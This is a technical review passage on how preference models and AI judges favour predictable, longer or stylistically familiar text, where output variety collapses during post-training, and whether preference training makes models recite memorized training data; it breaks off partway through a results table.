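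Sharpening increases the share of answers that the reference model was already likely to give. These are usually stock phrases and standard plots rather than passages from a particular document, so sharpening isn't the same as copying.

### Familiarity, quality and length

Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. A muddled sentence makes an answer less helpful and harder to predict, so raters who care only about clarity would produce a positive $\alpha$.

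Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate predictability from quality when they tried to build pairs of very short stories that differed only in predictability. In one version they generated stories with more randomness, and in another they selected the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories. They then rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a clock that is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. With eight pairs and two raters, this only suggests that part of the measured $\alpha$ may be a sensible preference for coherent text.

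Length could also inflate $\alpha$. The opening words of a text are the hardest to predict, and a short text has few later words to lower its average unpredictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini found this when a model's one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely unpredictable. They reduced the problem by showing the model the writing prompt first. If longer answers are more predictable per token and raters also prefer them, a regression with no term for length, such as Zhang and colleagues', will attribute some of length's effect to familiarity.

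Raters seem to like longer answers, though estimates of how much vary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preferred answers are longer on average and that preference models have rewarded length regardless of quality since the earliest work on language models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest difference in length in the preference data it examined, and found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. Longer answers are also sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing length's influence more than doubled preference models' failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

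### Other biases in preference models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, then with a version of the correct one nearly three times as long. An older model did no better than chance on answers of normal length, but picked the correct answer far more often when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers.

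All five also penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the preference model could otherwise get right, the model favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other superficial features that can affect scores, including exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs.

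The objective amplifies all of these biases. If bold text adds 0.3 points to an answer's score, then training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of that answer over the same answer without bold text by about 20. Chatbots could therefore become uniform in layout and tone even if raters had no preference for familiar words.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether preference models favour the style of particular language models. They compared preference scores for 4,800 answers with how predictable each answer was to one language model relative to nine others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, in either direction. This suggests that a preference model can reward or penalise one model's style. The comparison doesn't test typicality bias in general, because measuring predictability relative to other models removes whatever is predictable to all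 of them.

### Whether AI judges share the bias

Developers often replace human raters with AI models, but this doesn't remove typicality bias if the models share it. In UltraFeedback, one of the four additional datasets that Zhang and colleagues checked, GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers, and the ones it preferred also tended to be more predictable.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared AI and human verdicts on answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers couldn't measure how predictable GPT-4 found each answer, but they could for six open models. Four of these favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference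 whether the judge had written the answer itself. Several Llama models showed the same pattern. A judge's apparent preference for its own writing may therefore be mostly a preference for predictable text.

However, predictability explains only part of what AI judges choose. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had AI judges choose between answers to multiple-choice questions, often in different languages. In the judge they analysed in detail, preference correlated modestly with the difference in predictability, at about −0.3 to −0.4 (negative because less predictable answers did worse). The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in predictability was the same.

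If preference training itself strengthened the bias, each generation of AI judges could pass a stronger one to the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. The data do not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

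The judges' existing bias toward predictable text was also weak. Near an even split, the $\alpha$ of 0.57 from HelpSteer means that an answer's chance of being preferred rises by about 14 percentage points for each nat per token (a unit of log-probability) by which it is more predictable. For OLMo-2's judges, the rise was 5 to 7 points per nat, while for Zephyr's judges the chance fell by 2 to 8 points. Most of these estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison with HelpSteer is rough because one study used stories and the other used answers to questions. Each pair of stories also came from two different training stages, so a judge that preferred the later model's writing for another reason would appear to prefer predictability.

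Training changed the judges' other preferences more. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges came to favour longer stories more strongly, while OLMo-2's came to favour shorter ones. The wording of the question mattered even more. Every judge could distinguish a story from a version with its words in random order when asked which was "better", but no trained judge could reliably do this when asked which was "more creative". One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Using that judge to reward creativity would push the generator toward nonsense instead of familiar text.

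## Where language models lose variety

In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared language models fine-tuned on example answers with models also trained with reinforcement learning against a preference model. The extra training made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in general instruction following. Later researchers attributed losses of variety to different training stages, such as preference optimization for stories and fine-tuning for reasoning problems. Only some of these stages use a judge, so finding where variety falls helps show whether the judge is responsible.

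### Three training lines from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage of post-training. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy from every stage. The 13 versions are the base model and 12 models trained from it along three paths.

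The Think line writes out its reasoning before answering. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same three stages but answers directly, and its fine-tuning data came from more sources. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

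The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They measured the average difference in meaning between the answers, excluding the written reasoning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
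| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in the Think line happened during fine-tuning, which uses no judge. Karouzos and colleagues think the two teachers' answers covered a narrow range and the model reproduced it. A judge may still have contributed indirectly, since both teachers had gone through reinforcement learning and could have passed on the narrowness they acquired from it.

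DPO removed 23% in the Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line, which had less variety left. Because the Think line had little left to remove, the 4% isn't evidence that DPO is harmless.

The Instruct line's 38% is also misleading. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and ended at 62%. Fine-tuning on broader data therefore restored some of the variety that the narrow data had removed. Because both lines passed through the same narrow model, they are also poor evidence for the study's conclusion that the choice of data affects when variety disappears but not how much remains at the end.

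RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also learned less, and a model that has barely changed will keep its variety. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge rated RL-Zero's stories about as highly as the base model's.

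Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. On GSM8K, the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety. That stage had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective preserved the earlier mix of correct methods.

Reasoning before answering didn't cause the Think model's loss of variety. When the researchers made it skip the reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but its answers were no more varied, except for stories, which became slightly more varied.

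### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety was worthless. If a model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, training that removes the wrong ones makes its answers more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers, $D_a$, and then the average distance between the correct ones only, $D_c$. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

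$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

Suppose training lowers $D_a$ from 0.30 to 0.15 and $D_c$ from 0.20 to 0.14. The 0.06 drop in $D_c$ is narrowing among correct answers, and it accounts for 40% of the 0.15 drop in $D_a$. The other 60% comes from removing mistakes.

In the experiment, narrowing made up 83% of the loss on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is probably too low, because a measure designed for the meaning of sentences can easily miss similarities in how programs are built. In a separate comparison of program structure, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs were quite similar.

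When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling several answers and taking the most common one can help less. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15% and the Think model's by only 7%. Voting lowers accuracy when a model's usual answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the majority answer was less accurate than a single answer for every model.

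This method can't be applied to stories because they have no correct answer. Think and Instruct both lost 63% of the base model's variety in story writing, but the AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one story, but may not be for a magazine that wants 100 different ones.

### Different words, same meaning

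The Think model's stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. A score that counts distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in other open-ended tasks.

The two scores can diverge because a model can paraphrase. "Old Elias climbed to the lamp" and "The keeper went up to tend his light" share few words, but they begin the same story. The base model's wording score may also be low because the model tends to repeat phrases within a story, a tendency that training usually removes. A developer who checks only for repeated phrases could therefore conclude that training had increased variety.

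### The case against preference optimization

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) repeats a claim that fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it. The claim comes from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026). Liu tested Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, at three stages, asking each version 200 questions from TruthfulQA ten times each and grouping answers that shared enough two-word sequences.

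| Stage | Questions with only one group of answers | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |

The average number of groups fell by 0.65 during fine-tuning and by 0.62 during DPO, which makes the two stages about equally responsible for the loss of variety. Liu acknowledges that both reduced variety significantly, but concludes from the middle column that DPO is the main cause. That conclusion rests on a difference of five questions out of 200, between three (1.5%) and eight (4.0%).

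The result also doesn't hold for every model. In a second line of models, Tulu 3, only one question in 200 ended up with a single group after all the training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues quote much larger figures, with 40% to 79% of questions having a single group, but these come from a third model, Qwen3-14B. Its developers haven't published a version saved between fine-tuning and preference training, so nobody can tell which stage caused its losses.

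The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Liu grouped answers by wording, while Karouzos and colleagues compared their meaning, and fine-tuning can leave variety in wording intact. On 322 of 790 questions, Qwen3-14B's ten answers fell into several groups by wording but only one by meaning. Longer answers also have more room to differ in wording. On 50 questions, raising the limit on Qwen's answers from 40 tokens to 200 cut the share of questions with a single group from 32% to 8%.

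The largest difference is probably the training data. On TruthfulQA itself, the Think line lost 79% of its variety in meaning, far more than any loss in Zephyr. The effect of fine-tuning on variety depends on how varied the example answers are.

### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat both themselves and one another, so users can't get variety by switching between companies' models. They generated 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

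These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though they say this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But the lower end of the range between models is no higher than the usual score for two different ideas.

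The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of the answers from 25 models showed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But when Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest used many rarer images. This example favours the case for lost variety, because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so today.

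*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) collected prompts and human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and had models write stories from the same prompts. Annotators judged which of two stories was closer to a third. The paper found that the human stories were consistently less alike than the models' stories, and that stories from the same model were especially similar. One person's stories would probably resemble each other too, so the similarity between different models is more informative.

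In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using five versions of the request "write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and someone called Elias in 26%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

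Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source in Olmo 3's public training data. Only about 4% of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This suggests that the later stages contributed more than their size would imply, but not that a judge preferred lighthouses. For DPO, they counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, the data contained no preference for lighthouses that DPO could reinforce. Because they traced single words rather than passages, their results are evidence of lost variety but not of copying.

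Two larger studies from autumn 2026 found that models share some habits but not others. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words and phrases were common in only one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's models opened 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

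The models could still vary their writing. Each used between about 9,800 and 20,000 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of published poems. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the published collection has only 1,442 poems, and 1% of a small list of rhymes is very few pairs.

Language models also reuse a few character names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models. With ordinary prompts, models gave their most frequent name to an average of 21% of named characters. That name usually varied by language and model, but Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most frequent in all four languages. In French, 17% of named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of newborns. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the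 leading name's share fell to 8%, but the models still tended to concentrate on a few new ones, such as Hemlock.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

Repeating a name is mostly harmless, but models can also lose variety in the opinions they express. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. Every training example favoured the same side. They fine-tuned three models this way, trained one of them with DPO as well, and trained another by reinforcement learning against a preference model.

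All three methods made the favoured side the default. Fine-tuned models chose it on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect also carried over to topics missing from the training data and to answers in the models' own words. This kind of narrowing therefore doesn't require a learned judge, although training with one also produces it.

With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. This was mostly a loss of ability rather than a refusal, because they usually could no longer recognize which answer expressed that side. Fine-tuning them just to recognize the two sides restored much of the ability and mostly preserved their default side. The loss came later in free-form answers, and some models that had stopped choosing the other side's answer could still argue for that side.

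Real training data are rarely so one-sided, so the experiment doesn't measure how much variety current chatbots have lost. It does show that the rare words and rhymes in the poetry study may not survive further training. A model can remain able to produce an alternative on request for a while and then lose that ability.

### Collapse from limited data

Variety can also disappear by chance, without a judge or one-sided examples. Suppose a language uses two words equally often, and a model estimates their frequencies from two random examples. Half the time, the examples contain one of each word, and the model gets the frequencies right. Otherwise, both examples contain the same word, and the model gives the other a probability of zero. Neither word is favored on average, but two words drawn from the same model match 75% of the time on average, instead of 50%.

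Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this idea into a formula. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the next word, $q$ the fitted model's, and $C(p)$ the chance that two draws from $p$ match. The ratio $R=C(q)/C(p)$ is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if it is too varied. Averaged over many fits to fresh samples,

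$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\left[V+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b\right]$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the fitted probabilities and $b$ is their average error. In the two-word example, $b$ is zero, $V$ is 0.25 and $C(p)$ is 0.5, so the average ratio is 1.5.

The first two terms in the brackets can only increase repetition, but the third can increase or reduce it. A model that starts out giving every word about the same probability gives common words too little, which makes the third term negative and its output too varied. Limited data therefore don't always cause collapse.

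The researchers tested the formula by training 10,000 small language models on each of two artificial languages, with 100 models at each of 100 dataset sizes. For the first language, the models started from random parameters. They were too varied with the least data, but too repetitive at most dataset sizes. For the second, the models started with a strong bias toward a few common words, and fine-tuning on limited data left them too repetitive. In both cases, more data brought the models closer to the right amount of variety.

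The same happened with real data. The researchers asked four chatbots with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer opinion surveys as members of demographic groups. For three of the four, two answers from the model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two real members of the group. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 human answers, all four were typically within 10% of the human level. A little fine-tuning could reduce variety at first. On one survey, the fourth model, which had started closest to the human level, gave answers that matched more than twice as often as people's before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four toward the human level.

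These results show that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily narrow a model. With enough examples, it teaches the model about as much variety as the examples contain. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which data from two teachers removed variety and data from more sources restored some of it. But choosing among a few survey answers is much easier to learn than the full range of human stories, so 3,000 examples would probably not be enough for fiction.

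Limited data alone can't easily explain why different companies' models all write about Elias, because chance errors should give each model its own favourites, as with "plea" in Gemma's poems. A favourite that the models share must have a common cause, such as overlapping training data, training on each other's outputs, or [raters who prefer familiar text]. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the first two may explain the similarity between models, but say that companies disclose too little about their training to be sure.

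## Whether preference training makes models repeat source text

In most before-and-after measurements, post-training makes models recite less of their training data, whether word for word or nearly so, although much of the text stays stored. Rewarding familiar text can make outputs less varied, but that loss of variety doesn't imply recitation. A chatbot that names every lighthouse keeper Elias may never repeat a sentence that someone else wrote.

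### When sharpening would lead to copying

A reward for familiarity can produce a copy only if the most likely continuation is a memorized passage. That is plausible halfway through a famous speech, where a model that has memorized the speech may give each next word a probability near one. It is less obvious when a user just asks for a story.

Suppose that a model asked for a story recites one particular passage of 100 tokens once in a million tries. Otherwise it has four equally good choices for each token, so it writes one of about $10^{60}$ new openings. The stored passage is rare, but it is still about $10^{54}$ times as likely as any single new opening. Sharpening with an exponent of $s$ changes the odds of the stored passage against all the new openings together to

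$$\frac{(10^{-6})^s}{10^{60}\,(10^{-60})^s}=10^{54s-60}$$

The model is as likely to recite the passage as not when $s$ is about 1.11. With the exponent of 6.7 from the earlier example of typicality bias, it would recite the passage almost every time. If raters respond to average predictability per token instead, the exponent is 1.057, and the model would recite the passage about once in 840 stories. In theory, then, sharpening whole answers strongly enough leads to copying, but nobody knows whether preference models sharpen that strongly.

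The calculation also assumes that training reaches its target. A passage the model writes once in a million answers may never come up during training, and so may never be rewarded. If it does come up, the preference model may give it a low score for not fitting the request.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, show that what a model learns in post-training depends on its own answers. They trained six open models on knowledge questions and tracked false statements in the models' reasoning. When a false statement appeared in a rewarded answer, the models' later recall of it in multiple-choice tests rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. On one of the two datasets, the models learned statements they had immediately retracted about as strongly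 as the others, since the reward depended only on the final answer. The study tested short claims rather than passages, but for training to reinforce a recited passage, the model would presumably also have to generate it and then be rewarded for it.

### Pretraining text before and after

The best evidence that preference training makes models repeat source text comes from Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. They had language models continue novels from an opening sentence, then searched 900 million web documents for word sequences from the continuations. Their "Creativity Index" falls as more of a text consists of sequences that already exist online. Across three families of models, the index was 30.1% lower after preference training than in the base models.

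When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the index fell by only 8.9%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had adopted a style that people prefer. They also caution that a match needn't mean the model memorized a particular document, and a match of five or six words is often a stock phrase. A comparison with base models can't show whether preference training or the fine-tuning before it caused the drop.

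In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) tested the training stages separately on Llama 3.1 8B and the Tulu 3 models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from it. They gave each model the opening of a web or book passage and counted how often the model's text contained more than half of the real continuation in the same order. They also had the models write stories, poems and speeches, and counted how many 11-word sequences from this writing appeared in the Pile, a large text collection. Finally, they asked the models for well-known poems and book openings by title.

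| Stage | Web passages continued | Book passages continued | 11-word overlap in creative writing | Known works recited on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4% | 16.0% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 22.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the drop in overlap for book passages, but in creative writing the overlap fell mostly in the later stages, where a reward for familiar text should have raised it. Chen and colleagues also calculated a version of the Creativity Index, which for stories went from 0.378 in the base model to 0.352 after fine-tuning and 0.488 after the later stages, whereas Lu and colleagues found that it fell. The two studies used different models, prompts and web collections, so it isn't clear why they disagree. But preference training evidently doesn't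 always increase overlap with existing text.

Deployed chatbots reuse more existing text than people do. In the study by Aerni and colleagues, 7% to 15% of the text in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests belonged to strings of at least 50 characters found online. The median for human writing on the same kinds of task was zero. Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of answers containing a 100-character match and about 0.01% containing a 1,000-character match. The study didn't test the corresponding base models, so it can't show whether preference training raised or lowered these rates.

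### Suppressed but still stored

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Tulu 3 models almost stopped continuing book passages but could recite known works on request as well as before. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the models respond to passages differently, since a chatbot given the opening of a book may comment on it instead of continuing it.

The same researchers also used preference training to reduce copying directly. They made 16,000 pairs, each containing a passage the model had memorized and a paraphrase of it, and trained the model to prefer the paraphrase. This cut the Tulu 3 model's 11-word overlap in creative writing from 8.7% to 5.5%. Another version learned to follow an instruction about whether copying was allowed. It continued 7.6% of web passages when told not to copy and 16.1% when copying was allowed. With permission, it recited known works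 27.5% of the time, almost as often as before the training, so the passages were clearly still in the model.

The same thing happens in larger models with whole books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book appears in a model's outputs over many attempts, counting every matching run of at least five words. For Llama 3.1 405B, coverage was as high as 92.0% in the base model, fell to 10.5–24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose again to 49.7–80.3% after further fine-tuning. That fine-tuning didn't include the tested books, so the model must have retained their wording through instruction tuning. High coverage can still consist mostly of short matches. In similar tests of three other models, about three quarters of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten words.

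*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 95.8% of one book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of its experiments, which covered four companies' models, recovered 10% or less. The results show that models can still repeat memorized text after post-training. There is no comparison with base models, so it is unclear whether post-training made this more likely.

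Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of the stored trace survives post-training. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after replacing about 0.2% of the data with new documents. The documents came in 7,814 matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which one in each pair was included. The original model, trained on neither document, served as a control. Training on a new document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token relative to its partner. They then put both models through identical fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the difference remained. This is evidence only that the trace is stored, because 0.022 nats per token makes a 100-token passage about nine times as likely, which is far too little to make a model recite it.

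### Demonstrations and prompts

A model could also repeat data from post-training. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) traced synthetic programs through each stage of training the 1.8-billion-parameter model Gemini Nano-1. They removed a piece of each program and asked the model to fill it in. An example counted as memorized if the model's answer was within a 10% edit distance of the original and a control model that had never trained on the example got it wrong.

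The model memorized 319 of the programs when fine-tuned on them. After reinforcement learning on other data, it still reproduced 43% to 47% of these across the three KL penalties the researchers tested. They say most memorized examples stay memorized, but in this test slightly fewer than half did.

The penalty mattered much more for a second set of programs, which contained invented file paths that included people's names. Each path appeared in about 15 programs. The fine-tuned model reproduced the paths in 54.8% of its completions. Reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged with a penalty weight of 0.5, but lowered it to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005. The strong penalty preserved the reference model's copying, but the weak one allowed training to remove the paths, since nothing in particular would make the preference model score them highly.

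Models seldom repeat the prompts used in reinforcement learning, because training rewards the answers and doesn't teach the model to predict the prompts. Pappu and colleagues found that, even with the weakest penalty, their model memorized fewer than 0.5% of prompts after 70 passes through the data. The rate stayed below 1% with a larger model and other datasets.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, nevertheless got a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero to produce some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen about a million times during that training, from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The researchers can't explain the mechanism. Part of the rise could come from the model learning what such questions look like in general. Comparing them with similar questions that weren't used in training would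 show whether it does.

They also compared a million texts from OLMo 2 13B with the 939,000 examples used to fine-tune it. Matching by spelling found almost no copies, while matching by meaning found at least ten times as many. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer options. The spelling score was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, although most people would call it a copy. The count by meaning may be too high, because the fine-tuning data contain many versions of the same problems, and a new problem of the same type could match one of them just as closely.

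### The preference model's data

Pappu and colleagues also came close to testing the copying argument directly. They trained a preference model on the synthetic programs until it gave high scores to those labelled good, then used it to train a generator that had never seen the missing pieces. The generator reproduced 0.9% of those pieces, compared with 17.6% for a model fine-tuned on the same programs. For the file paths, the rates were 0% and 50%.

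A score is a single number, so it gives the generator very little information about which wording would score higher. The generator has to produce a file path by chance before the preference model can reward it. The preference model's scores may well have peaked at its training examples, as in the copying argument, but the generator couldn't find those peaks.

Weakening the KL penalty to 0.005 didn't make the generator copy any programs. Instead, it answered every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in one set of programs that the preference model had learned to score highly. The researchers then trained another preference model on the file paths alone and kept the weak penalty, but still found no clear case of copying.

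Generators memorize much more of the preference data when developers train them on it directly, as in DPO. With a related method, identity preference optimization, Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs, about as many as the fine-tuned model did. But they reproduced only 0.6% of the file paths. The comparison is rough because Gemma and Gemini Nano-1 are different models, but it suggests that copying depends more on whether the generator trains on the text itself than on whether anyone preferred that text.

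### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies changed only the reward for familiarity. A future experiment could do so by building on the design of Banaei and colleagues, in which a coin flip decides which passage from each matched pair is inserted into the pretraining data and which is left out. Some passages should appear many times, because the effect of a single exposure is too weak to detect. In Banaei and colleagues' tests, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

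The researchers would then fine-tune one base model and train several copies of the result with the same prompts, number of updates and KL penalty, changing only the preference model. One preference model would include a bonus for familiar text, another would have that bonus removed, and a third would score all answers equally, to show the effect of the rest of the training. Repeating this at several penalty strengths would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the penalty. Answer length should also stay the same, because longer answers have more chances to match source text.

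How much a model copies also depends on the kind of prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked the outputs of three open base models against their full training data. The longest match averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the opening of a training document, and 13 to 18 when it was an ordinary sentence. The experiment would need both kinds of prompt, since post-training could change how a model continues a book's opening without changing what it writes for ordinary users.

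If rewarding familiarity causes recitation, increasing the familiarity bonus relative to the penalty should make the inserted passages appear more often, but not the matched passages that were left out. If the outputs become more alike but the inserted passages appear no more often, the reward reduces variety without causing copying.

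## Training and prompting methods that keep language models varied

Developers can try to preserve variety by changing the reward, the penalty, the training data or just the prompt. The main results for these methods measure variety or quality, not whether outputs are new compared with the training data. This matters because post-trained models usually recite less than base models, so a method that restores a base model's variety might also restore some of its copying.

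### Making all good answers equally likely

Ordinary preference training keeps the reference model's imbalance between equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel it with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer picks a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good. The good answer that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, $z$, and the new score is

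$$\bar R(y)=\begin{cases}R(y) & \text{if } R(y)<\tau\\[4pt] R(z)+\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } R(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

With this score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ cancels out of the training target, and every good answer gets the same probability. Suppose two correct answers score 1, and the reference model gives one 15% of the time and the other 1%. The ordinary target keeps their odds at 15 to 1. At $\beta=0.1$, MARA raises the rarer answer's score by $0.1\times\log 15$, or 0.27, which makes the two equally likely. At $\beta=0.001$, an increase of 0.0027 is enough.

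Above the threshold, however, a better answer has no advantage. In the earlier example of a familiar answer that scores 0.75 and a rarer one that scores 1, a threshold of 0.7 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would lower the better answer's score to 0.94. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of exact wordings rather than ideas. If a model can recommend tea in one sentence and coffee in 1,000 different paragraphs, all of them good, a model that matched the new target would recommend coffee 99.9% of the time. In practice the program also picks the anchor from the current batch, so it can't promote a good answer that the model never produces.

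On the task of choosing randomly between 1 and 2, nearly every ordinary run ended up giving only one number, but many MARA runs gave both about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests. They tested MARA with each direction of the KL penalty and compared it to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

| Training | Score from a second preference model | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
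|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
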